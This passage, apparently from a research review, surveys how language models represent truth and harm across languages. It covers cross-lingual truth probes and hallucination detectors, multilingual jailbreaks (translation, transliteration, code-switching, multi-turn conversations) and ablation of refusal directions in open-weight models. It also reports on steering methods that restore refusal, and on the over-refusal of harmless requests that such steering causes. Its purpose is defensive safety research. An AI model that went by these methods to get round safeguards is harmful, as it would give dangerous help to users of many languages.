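The method takes an activation in another language, subtracts that language's average activation, μ_L, applies a rotation R and adds the English average, μ_E. The researchers fitted R so that the activations for 750 translated claims came as close as possible to those for the English versions. They used truth labels to choose up to three layers in each model, but not to calculate R. They did not change the models' weights.

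An orthogonal transformation of this kind preserves all distances, so it cannot add information about a claim or remove distracting information. It can only change the directions along which the information lies. In the researchers' simplified example, true and false Arabic claims separate perfectly along one axis, but the model's output depends on another. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees makes the claims separate along the axis that the output depends on.

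RoSh raised the average AUC of verdicts in languages other than English from 0.823 to 0.859. The AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.841 for Llama-3B in Arabic, and from 0.646 to 0.896 for Mistral-7B in Portuguese. Some other verdicts that were originally poor improved less. For DeepSeek-67B in Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

RoSh reduced the share of claims that a model judged correctly in English but wrongly in translation from 15.7% to 12.3%. About four fifths of these errors remained, even though RoSh closed 75% of the average AUC gap. The two measures can differ because accuracy also depends on where the cut-off between true and false is set.

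The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary change to the activations would help. In this comparison, the average AUC was 0.820 with the activations unchanged. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers matched each translated claim with the wrong English claim before fitting the rotation, and to 0.658 when they used a random rotation.

These results suggest that smaller models sometimes represent truth along different directions in different languages. The evidence is only indirect, because Ahmad and colleagues did not apply an English truth probe to the other languages. An earlier version of their study claimed that, outside English, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the verdict. They dropped this explanation after finding that the angle was also close to 90 degrees in English, where the verdict worked much better.

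### Hallucination detectors in English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested classifiers outside the language they were trained in, but the labels marked whether a model's answer was a hallucination, not whether a given statement was true or false. They asked six models 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. They then trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the model's internal signals.

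The network used several features rather than a single direction, including how much the activations changed between layers, how the attention patterns changed, and how confident the model was in each word. The table shows its AUC on Arabic and English answers after training on the same language or the other one.

| Model | Arabic answers: trained on Arabic | Arabic answers: trained on English | English answers: trained on English | English answers: trained on Arabic |
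|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |

Training the detector on the other language lowered its AUC by an average of 0.12 on Arabic answers and 0.13 on English ones. Alansari and colleagues say that performance fell in every model, but for Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English did just as well on Arabic answers as the one trained on Arabic. Transfer failed completely in SILMA, a version of Gemma-2-9B optimised for Arabic. The AUC there was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank hallucinations and correct answers the wrong way round.

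Changing the dataset could reduce a detector's performance as much as changing the language. The researchers also used HalluScore, a set of questions written to test hallucination in Arabic. When they trained ALLaM's detector on HalluScore and tested it on the Arabic TruthfulQA answers, the AUC was 0.444, compared with 0.507 after training on English TruthfulQA answers. For ALLaM, training on similar questions in English worked better than training on different questions in Arabic, though neither detector was useful.

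The cross-language results also depended on rescaling the features separately in each language, which Alansari and colleagues did because the models assigned systematically lower probabilities to Arabic words. This removes some differences between the languages before the detector processes the features. Someone using the detector on Arabic would therefore need a set of Arabic answers for the rescaling, though the answers would not need labels.

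### From Hindi and English to Hinglish

Many people mix languages within a sentence, and a detector trained on either language alone may not work on the mixture. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested this with Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh gave Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reading-comprehension questions in Hindi, English and Hinglish, and labelled an answer faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer and a hallucination otherwise.

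Singh made the Hinglish questions from the Hindi ones, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations from a dictionary. He then trained linear probes on Hindi or English activations and tested them on Hinglish. The table compares their AUC at the last token of the model's answer with that of probes trained on Hinglish.

| Model | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Hinglish |
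|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

Singh also tested the probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the English-trained probes scored between 0.876 and 0.917. Averaged over both positions, the English probes scored 0.034 lower than probes trained on Hinglish, and the Hindi probes scored about 0.010 higher. These averages come from his detailed results and differ from those in his text.

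The Hindi probes' strong results on Hinglish may overstate how well they transfer. Every Hinglish question is an edited version of a Hindi question, and Singh trained the Hindi probes on all the Hindi questions, so their training data included the original of every test question. This could explain how they outperformed the probes trained on Hinglish, which Singh tested only on questions left out of their training data.

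The labels are a larger problem because very few Hinglish answers were faithful. Llama answered 86.4% of the questions faithfully in English but only 24.4% in Hinglish. The figures were 81.5% and 5.9% for Qwen, and 60.9% and less than 1% for Mistral. Mistral's AUC of 0.991 on Hinglish was therefore calculated from a set of 2,242 answers, of which at most 22 were faithful.

Such low rates also suggest that the word-overlap measure may have marked many correct answers as wrong. If Mistral replied in English when the reference answer was in Hindi, or wrote a full sentence when the reference was a single word, a correct reply would count as a hallucination. A probe could then do very well by detecting the language or length of the reply. Native speakers would need to check a sample of the answers to find out.

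Singh also describes a 2026 study by Alvi and colleagues, who reported that hallucination detection transferred strongly from English to French, Bangla and Amharic. Their method combined activations from many layers, so the result suggests that a more flexible detector might succeed where a single direction fails. It does not show that a single English direction works in Amharic.

Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities would allow a more direct test. Researchers could compute a truth direction from affirmative and negated English statements, then apply it unchanged to translations checked by native speakers. They should report results separately for facts that the model judges correctly in both languages, since a direction cannot separate true statements from false ones about facts the model never learned.

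### How the truth results compare with harm and refusal

Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts resemble, but only to a limited extent, the cases in which a model detects harm but does not refuse. In both, a probe recovers more information from the activations than the model's output reflects, and changing the activations improves the output.

The calibration problem that Aziz and colleagues propose for refusal cannot explain Llama-3B's verdicts, because a misplaced threshold would leave the AUC high. The verdict AUC was 0.523, so the ranking itself was near chance by the time the model produced its output. This looks more like a mismatch in direction, which fits the finding that rotation alone achieved 74% of RoSh's improvement and the shift alone only 43%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap.

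Truth verdicts and refusals also measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues asked the models directly whether a claim was true, so a wrong verdict was a failure at the task. A model that answers a harmful request may recognise the harm but answer anyway because its training never taught it to refuse such requests in that language. Zhao and colleagues used a closer equivalent to the truth verdict when they added a question to English requests asking whether the request could cause harm. Asking that question in Swahili or Khmer would show whether models can report harm in languages in which they rarely refuse.

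Judging whether a statement is true also takes more specific knowledge than judging whether a request is harmful. A model that knows little Tamil might recognise that a request concerns weapons without knowing the Tamil name of a French city. This could be why harm directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones much more often than chance in Burmese and Amharic, while several of the truth probes that Li, Zhao and colleagues trained did no better than guessing in low-resource languages. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and harmless prompts that were easy to tell from harmful ones probably inflated the harm results.

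The best evidence that models fail to use information about truth comes from languages with plenty of training text, such as Arabic and Portuguese, but failures to refuse are most common in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Amharic. The truth results therefore make it more plausible that a model can hold information it doesn't use in another language, but they provide little evidence that this happens when a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba.

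## What shared directions explain about multilingual jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse. Two papers showed that translation alone could be enough. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 complied with about 1% of 520 harmful requests in English, but with 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried four low-resource languages for each request would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. ChatGPT's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.6% in English to an average of 14.9% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and GPT-4's rose from 1.0% to 10.2%. Adding a jailbreak instruction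 in English had a much larger effect, raising ChatGPT's share to 72.1% in English and to an average of 80.9% in the other languages.

If one direction controls refusal in many languages, as the ablation results suggest, these gaps need an explanation. The accounts in earlier sections explain them differently, so jailbreak data can help test those accounts.

### Translated requests in newer models

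Translating a single request now seems to work less often, at least on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven of them on 47 MultiJail prompts in English and four African languages. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of harmful replies, 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight prompts), and reached 13.0% in Swahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

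Marx and Dunaiski credit better safeguards for their lower Swahili rates, which they contrast with the 83.5% that Deng and colleagues reported in 2023 from the test with the added jailbreak instruction. But for translation alone, Deng and colleagues found a rate of only 7.9% in Swahili, so DeepSeek's 13.0% does not show progress. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress, since even the worst rate in 2026 was far below GPT-4's 53%. However, the prompts differed, and Marx and Dunaiski kept only those whose translations scored well above average.

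Conversations spread over several messages were much more effective, in English too. The rate of harmful replies in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and English had the highest average, followed by Afrikaans (69.4%) and Swahili (62.3%). The high English rates are unsurprising because these conversations had already worked as jailbreaks, but a weakness that is at least as bad in English is not mainly a multilingual one. The studies of refusal directions provide little evidence about it, since they test single requests and not conversations in which each message looks fairly innocent.

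The language gap varies widely among open models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that the rate at which Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers without calling a tool ranged from 1.7% to 24.5% across seven languages and was highest in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no such answers in any of the languages, although it did give harmful answers after calling a tool. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a similar spread in lower-resource European languages, where the average attack success rate ranged from 1.2% to 37.2% across open models.

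Developers' own documents are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests and notes that output quality varies by language. For the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic tested harmful requests only in English, so the 98.8% rate of harmless replies doesn't measure how the model replies in Swahili. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol is about jailbreaks in general. None of these statements establishes how reliably the models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages.

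A model can also fail its users by refusing legitimate questions. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, reports that GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. Unnecessary refusals seem rare in newer models, at least for medical questions.

### Four ways of changing the language of a request

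Most safety training text is in English. Requests can differ from it through translation, but people also mix languages or write Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues compared four such changes in Minionese, which applies each one to the same 385 matched pairs in 18 languages. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The table gives examples of how often these models failed to refuse the harmful prompts, with the researchers' explanations.

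| Change | What it does | How often models failed to refuse | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Changes the language | Llama: about 8% in the best-resourced tier, over 70% in the two lowest | The harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal, or breaks down altogether |
| Translationese | Changes the wording through repeated machine translation | Aya in Korean: 51%, compared with 14% for plain translation | The new wording makes harm harder to detect |
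| Transliteration | Changes the script | 84–99% for examples in Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi | The model loses the harmful meaning at an early stage |
| Code-switching | Mixes English with another language | Aya and Llama: 42–85% in Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní | The mixture disrupts how the model identifies the language |

These percentages probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack unless WildGuard classed it as a refusal. They excluded incoherent replies, but their filter checked only the language, characters and length, so a fluent reply that missed the point would still count. Such replies could be especially common after transliteration or repeated translation, which can obscure the meaning of a request.

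The transliteration results have another problem. On Qwen, the failure rate fell from 90% with plain translation to 0% with transliteration in Scottish Gaelic, and from 75% to 0% in Yoruba. Both languages already use Latin letters, so converting them to Latin script should change little except accents and similar marks. It's hard to see why such a small change would make the model refuse every harmful request. An error in the conversion or scoring seems more likely, and that possibility casts some doubt on the claim that script determines how well transliteration works.

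### What happens inside the models

The main internal measurements in Minionese cover only plain translation. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in English, then measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in other languages. Along the first direction, the gap in other languages averaged 62% of the English gap in Aya, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. The gaps along the other four directions were generally near zero or negative.

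This supports the idea of a single shared direction with a weaker signal outside English. The fitting method rewarded separation in other languages as well as English, so it probably made the first direction look more universal than it is. Even so, the gap was near zero in Swahili and in the five lowest-tier languages (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese). Aziz and colleagues got better results in Swahili and Yoruba with their pooled direction, perhaps because their harmless prompts were easier to tell from harmful ones.

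Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions that their probes used to detect harm in English and in other languages. It was 40–65° even for the best-resourced tier of languages and close to 90° for the lowest. These angles alone do not establish their conclusion that harm signals in low-resource languages point away from the refusal direction, because two probes can detect harm equally well along quite different directions.

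Languages with stronger harm signals tended to have stronger refusal signals in Qwen (correlation 0.53), but weaker ones in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). A weak harm signal therefore does not fully explain multilingual jailbreaks in at least two of the three models. Something else must affect how the harm signal leads to refusal, as Kompella and Mahajan's results for Indian languages also suggest.

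The proposed explanation for code-switching, that confusion about the language causes the failure to refuse, is still a hypothesis. Ifebi and colleagues did not test it by altering the models' activations, and they describe all their links between internal measurements and behaviour as correlational.

### Which languages should fail

Wang and colleagues attribute failures in low-resource languages to poor separation, Aziz and colleagues to low harmfulness scores, and Oppong and colleagues to a nearly absent English signal. All three explanations predict more failures in languages with fewer resources, so observing that pattern cannot distinguish between them.

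The GPT-4 results show why raw jailbreak rates are a poor test. Yong and colleagues labelled replies as unclear if they made no sense or neither helped nor refused. The last column of the table excludes those replies and gives the share of the rest in which GPT-4 engaged with the request.

| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear | Engaged, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
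| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guaraní | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in any other language in the table, even though the first column shows a lower jailbreak rate for Hmong than for Zulu. The jailbreak rate is low because the model was confused, and confusion prevents harmful answers only by making the model useless to the people using it. A direction can at most predict whether a model will refuse. If the model doesn't refuse, whether its answer is harmful or muddled also depends on how well it handles the language.

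The least-resourced languages don't always have the highest failure rates. In Minionese, with plain translation, Aya failed to refuse 95% of harmful prompts in Swahili, but only about 35% on average in the lowest-resource tier. Harmful and harmless prompts also separated less clearly in Swahili than in other languages of its tier, which supports weak separation as an explanation for the failures. This evidence is more convincing than the same comparison on PolyRefuse because Minionese's harmful and harmless prompts are matched pairs.

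But Swahili does not work well for jailbreaks on every model. In 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies less often in Swahili (7.9%) than in Bengali (28.3%) or Thai (18.1%), although Thai has more training text. A useful prediction therefore has to specify the model as well as the language. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts can be measured for each model, whereas a language's resource tier is the same for all of them. Ifebi and colleagues report that failures rise sharply between their second and third tiers, but this hides large differences. Llama, for example, failed to refuse only 15% of the time in Hindi, which is in the third tier.

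### Whether a better grasp of the language is enough

A model that understands Swahili better should find it easier to recognise a harmful request, but it should also find it easier to give a useful harmful answer. Deng and colleagues' tests of open models illustrate the second effect. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, was more dangerous in the language it understood better. It gave unsafe replies to 57.1% of requests in English but only 23.5% in Bengali, where three quarters of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

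SeaLLM-v2, which was trained on Southeast Asian languages, including examples of how to respond to users, had more encouraging results. Its unsafe rate was 4.4% in Thai, 2.9% in Vietnamese and 6.0% in Javanese, below ChatGPT's rate in all three. But the rate was 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili, which its developers did not focus on. Deng and colleagues credit safety training in the target languages, but the model also saw more ordinary text in them, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

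Marx and Dunaiski's results also suggest that fluency in a language doesn't by itself make a model refuse reliably in it. In conversations of several messages, models that respond well in Afrikaans gave harmful replies at rates close to those in English. Harmful replies were more common in Afrikaans than in Swahili, although the two languages make up the same share of Common Crawl. When native speakers conducted the conversations, the Afrikaans rate rose to 89.4%.

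This fits the view that recognising harm and acting on it are separate steps. Better language ability might help a model recognise harm in Guaraní, where even a probe may detect little sign of it, but would not necessarily make the model act on the harm it recognises in Swahili. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those it gave to an English jailbreak, so better language ability could also make failures more serious.

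### Mixed languages, scripts and local phrasing

If one direction controls refusal, the English part of a mixed request should help the model refuse it. Llama's results fit this prediction. It failed to refuse 82% of mixed requests with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu, compared with 100% and 97% after full translation. Aya's results fit less well. It failed to refuse 42–62% of mixed requests with Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, compared with an average of about 35% after full translation into the lowest-tier languages. Aya may treat mixed text differently, or it may have missed the harmful words and answered a harmless reading of the English ones, but the published rates are not enough to tell which.

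Mixing better-resourced languages seems to matter less. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested whether refusal depends on which part of a request is in which language. In four models, swapping the languages of the parts changed the refusal rate by an estimated 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish and −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese. Only one of the eight changes, for Mistral in Spanish, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These mostly small or uncertain effects don't establish a separate mechanism for mixed requests.

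Transliteration is more likely to be a separate problem. Aya refused most harmful requests in ordinary Korean but only 2% of them in Latin letters. The amount of Korean training text and Korean safety training can't explain this difference, because both are the same whichever script the user chooses. The model may not understand the transliterated requests well enough to detect the harm, in which case lowering its refusal threshold would help little. To confirm this, researchers would need to measure harm signals on the transliterated prompts and check whether the replies were harmful.

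Culturally adapted phrasing barely changed the activations in Oppong and colleagues' tests and is probably less distinct. The model may be unfamiliar with a phrase that local speakers recognise immediately, but that could be an ordinary failure of understanding.

### The consequence for open-weight models

Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public and edit its activations. The shared direction makes safeguards in these models easier to remove, because someone with only English prompts can weaken refusal in many languages at once. In Ivanova's tests, ablating the English direction raised the attack success rate in Belarusian from 16% to 91%. Adding safety training in more languages would not prevent this if refusal in each new language depended on the same direction.

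The transfer gives little help to someone who can already get harmful answers from the edited model in English. It matters more to people who want text in another language, such as propaganda or fraudulent messages, that the model would normally refuse to write. Editing the refusal direction doesn't add to the model's knowledge or its fluency in that language, so both still limit its answers.

### What remains unknown about frontier systems

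The multilingual direction studies mostly used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Ifebi and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models. Yong and colleagues showed that translation got past GPT-4's safeguards but could not determine why, because they had no access to its activations or training data.

Commercial systems may also have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, uses separate classifiers with Claude Opus 5 to block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. If such a system gives a harmful answer to a translated request, the model may have failed to refuse, and a classifier may also have missed the request. The answer alone cannot show whether either failure was related to a shared refusal direction.

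## Using English directions to restore refusal in other languages

The directions that make safeguards easier to remove might also help repair them. If a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba because its refusal signal is too weak, adding the refusal direction should strengthen that signal. Adding it to every prompt would be the simplest repair, but this would also move harmless requests towards refusal, like the request about yoga in the first section.

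In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found that steering every prompt raised refusal of both harmful and harmless requests in all seven models they tested.

A study that counts only harmful requests would miss this cost. Aziz and colleagues therefore measure selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

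Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 100 percentage points, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. In Burmese, Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses 40.2% of harmful requests and 8.0% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 32.2. One form of steering raised refusal of harmful requests to 91.3%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones to 92.2%, so selectivity fell to −0.9.

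### Steering only some prompts

Lee and colleagues' solution is conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a condition vector, c, to decide whether to intervene and a behaviour vector, v, to cause the refusal:

x′ = x + αv, if the similarity between x and c passes a threshold

x′ = x, otherwise

They computed c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless Alpaca instructions. They computed v by attaching typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies to Alpaca instructions and comparing the activations. They then searched for the layer and threshold to use for the condition.

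On English prompts, CAST raised refusal of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in a Qwen 1.5 model, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, based on Llama 3, refusal rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. The harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so they may have been easy to recognise. Researchers still compare new methods with CAST, as *PatchBench* (2026) does.

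A threshold chosen in English may be wrong in Khmer, because harmful prompts tend to score lower in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues designed their method to account for this shift.

### The conditional method step by step

Aziz and colleagues use the gate described earlier, a simple classifier that reads harm from a prompt's activations, to decide how to steer. Their procedure has five steps:

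1. At the extraction layer, compute a difference in means for each of the ten high-resource languages and scale each one to length 1.
2. Find ten perpendicular axes that cover the space these directions span. Projecting an activation onto the axes reduces its thousands of numbers to ten, written z.
3. Fit a logistic classifier, g = w · z + b, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, together with 32 of each from the target language.
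4. Choose the cut-off τ that gives the best F1 score.
5. Add the pooled direction u to prompts that the gate labels harmful, and ablate it from the rest.

The last step changes the activation as follows:

x′ = x + λu, if g > τ

x′ = x − (x · u) u, if g ≤ τ

The paper describes the fourth step inconsistently. In the main text, the cut-off depends only on the target-language examples, but in the pseudocode it depends on the whole training set. If the whole set were used, 64 prompts in Khmer would have little influence among 4,000 from other languages, so the large improvements after adding the 64 examples fit the main text better.

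The strength of the push, λ, is calculated only from high-resource languages, as the 75th percentile of their harmful scores minus the 25th percentile of their harmless scores. In the worked example from the first section, λ would be about 4.7. That would move a typical harmful prompt in the other language from 1 to 5.7 and a typical harmless prompt from −1 to 3.7, both past the refusal threshold of 2. The method therefore depends almost entirely on the gate to refuse harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones.

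Ablation is meant to prevent unnecessary refusals, and sometimes it does. Gemma-2-9B normally refuses 30.4% of harmless requests in Yoruba, and the version of the method that uses no target-language examples cut this to 19.6%. But ablation also makes the gate's mistakes more serious, because if the gate misses a harmful prompt that the model would have refused, the method removes the signal behind that refusal.

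### Gains in six low-resource languages

The table shows averages over Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. AdaSteer, a 2025 method by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, adds a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction in amounts that depend on the prompt. "Same data" means the high-resource prompts plus 32 target-language examples per class.

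| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate, with 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3% | 29.5% | 30.9 |
| CAST, same data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9% | 31.5% | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, same data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

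The gate clearly does best, but the comparison with the other methods probably overstates its advantage. CAST scored 33.6, no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer did far better with its original data than with the data Aziz and colleagues used. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well the older methods adapt to PolyRefuse. The 20.5-point improvement over the unmodified models is a better measure of the gate's effect.

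Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7% on average, but some increases were larger. Qwen's rate rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 7.0% to 15.6% in Khmer. The harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca tasks, and Balani and Panda's results suggest that a gate would make more mistakes on harmless requests that sound harmful.

Selectivity weights the two refusal rates equally, but most real requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests in a low-resource language are harmful. At the average rates in the table, the full method would refuse about two more harmful requests and about 28 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the harmful requests are.

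Aziz and colleagues also report that steering preserved general ability, because scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, barely changed in the four languages it covers. This is weak evidence because the models scored between 23% and 35% before steering, and guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so most of them had little measurable ability to lose. There is better evidence that steering barely slows the models, as it added only 0.7–2.2% to generation time.

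### Llama without target-language examples

Qwen and Gemma improved even when the gate had seen no examples in the target language. Qwen's average selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6, and Gemma's from 60.1 to 75.6. Llama's fell from 26.6 to 19.0, but with 32 examples per class it reached 41.5 and was higher than the unmodified model's in all six languages.

The ablation step probably explains much of Llama's loss. Its refusal of harmful requests fell in every language, including from 44.8% to 25.3% in Khmer, while its refusal of harmless ones changed little. A badly placed cut-off would produce this pattern, because the method would remove the refusal signal from harmful prompts it failed to flag. Leaving unflagged prompts unchanged would avoid this problem but lose the reduction in unnecessary refusals. Anyone using this method on a model like Llama should first collect examples in the target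 language, because a repair based only on other languages can make the model less safe.

### When the push does not work

Even with the examples, the models fail to refuse about a third of harmful requests when the method is used. As described earlier, most of Gemma's failures come from the gate, most of Qwen's come from the push, and Llama's come from both.

Instead of steering the model, an operator who trusts the gate could have the system return a fixed refusal, written by a native speaker, whenever the gate labels a prompt harmful. Based on Aziz and colleagues' breakdown, this would raise refusal of harmful requests from 62.6% to at least 84.5% in Qwen and from 48.0% to at least 67.9% in Llama. Gemma's rate would hardly change. However, every harmless prompt the gate wrongly flags would also be refused, whereas a steered model may still answer some of them.

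Tests on the Indonesian prompts in IndoSafety also suggest that adding the direction is the weaker part of the gated method. The researchers compared this method with adding the direction to every harmful prompt.

| Model | No intervention | Gate decides | Always add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% |

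A perfect gate would therefore have added only two to four percentage points. Llama did not refuse 49.8% of prompts about sensitive regional subjects even after the gate had flagged them and the method had added the direction. These prompts may need a different intervention, or the model may not have learned to refuse them in any language. Testing the same prompts in English would help show which explanation is right.

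### Anchoring to an English direction

Godwin Abuh Faruna tried a simpler repair that uses no target-language data at all. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes the method, LSR-Anchoring, and tests it mainly on Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. It takes a difference in means, v, from English prompts and raises any score below a chosen level α to that level:

x′ = x + max(0, α − x · v) v

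Unlike Aziz and colleagues' method, this one has no gate. If α is higher than every prompt's original score, all prompts end up with a score of α, and the direction no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model still refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, it must be using other information in the activations.

In Llama-3.1-70B, steering raised refusal of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four languages. But Faruna did not measure how often that model refused harmless requests. He infers from small changes in its output probabilities that steering preserved its general ability, but the change he measured exceeds his own limit in both African languages for which he reports it.

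Where refusals of harmless prompts were measured, the rates vary widely. Llama-3-8B refused 96–100% of harmless prompts, which makes the method useless for that model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest strength tested, with selectivity calculated from the reported rates.

| Language | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after | Harmless requests refused after | Selectivity after |
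|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 1 |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1 |

The results in Igbo and Igala look promising, but in Hausa the model refused half of all harmless requests, so the abstract's claim that harmless refusals stay below 8% on Qwen is wrong at this strength. Many of the apparent refusals in the smaller models were replies in which the model said it was unsure of the language. These replies give no harmful help, but they do not show that the model recognised the harm.

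Some of Faruna's figures cannot be right. Faruna defines the gain as the refusal rate after steering minus the rate before. On Llama-3-8B, adding the reported gain to the starting rate gives more than 100% in four of the six languages. In Igbo, for instance, a starting rate of 30% plus a gain of 80 points makes 110%.

His measure of "refusal centroid drift" also doesn't show how far the refusal signal has moved. It compares the average activation on harmful English prompts with the average on harmful prompts in another language, without subtracting the average on harmless prompts from either, so the result mixes the language of the prompts with their harmfulness. This may be why Arabic and Yoruba have similar drift, 0.90 and 0.95, although Llama-3-8B refuses 90% of harmful requests in Arabic and only 14% in Yoruba.

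### Whether Arabic is an exception

Faruna reports that English-derived steering fails in Arabic on every model and at every strength, and warns against using it there at all. But one of his tables shows a gain of 21 percentage points for Arabic on Llama-3-8B, which contradicts the claim. That figure is suspect, because the model already refused 90% of the time before steering, so the gain could be at most 10 points.

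The PolyRefuse results also point the other way, since Wang and colleagues sharply reduced refusal in Arabic by ablating the English direction.

The conflict could be due to how the study counted refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's tests, but 82.5% in tests by Aziz and colleagues. Different prompts may explain some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that Faruna's count missed many Arabic refusals. Arabic speakers could settle this by reading the replies from before and after steering. Until then, there isn't enough evidence to treat Arabic as an exception.

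### Detecting harm without steering

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), called MultiGuard in the published conference version, uses a model's activations only to detect harmful prompts. It first finds the layer where translations of the same sentence are most alike compared with unrelated sentences, which is layer 57 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B. It then averages each prompt's activations over all its tokens and passes the result to a small neural network.

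The researchers trained the network on 2,800 English examples that they machine-translated into other languages. They covered 73 languages, counting 20 ciphers such as Base64, and used only half of the 73 for training. On the other half, OMNIGUARD's average accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a separate safety model that they fine-tuned on the same languages. OMNIGUARD was about 120 times faster than the next fastest detector because it reuses activations that the main model already computes.

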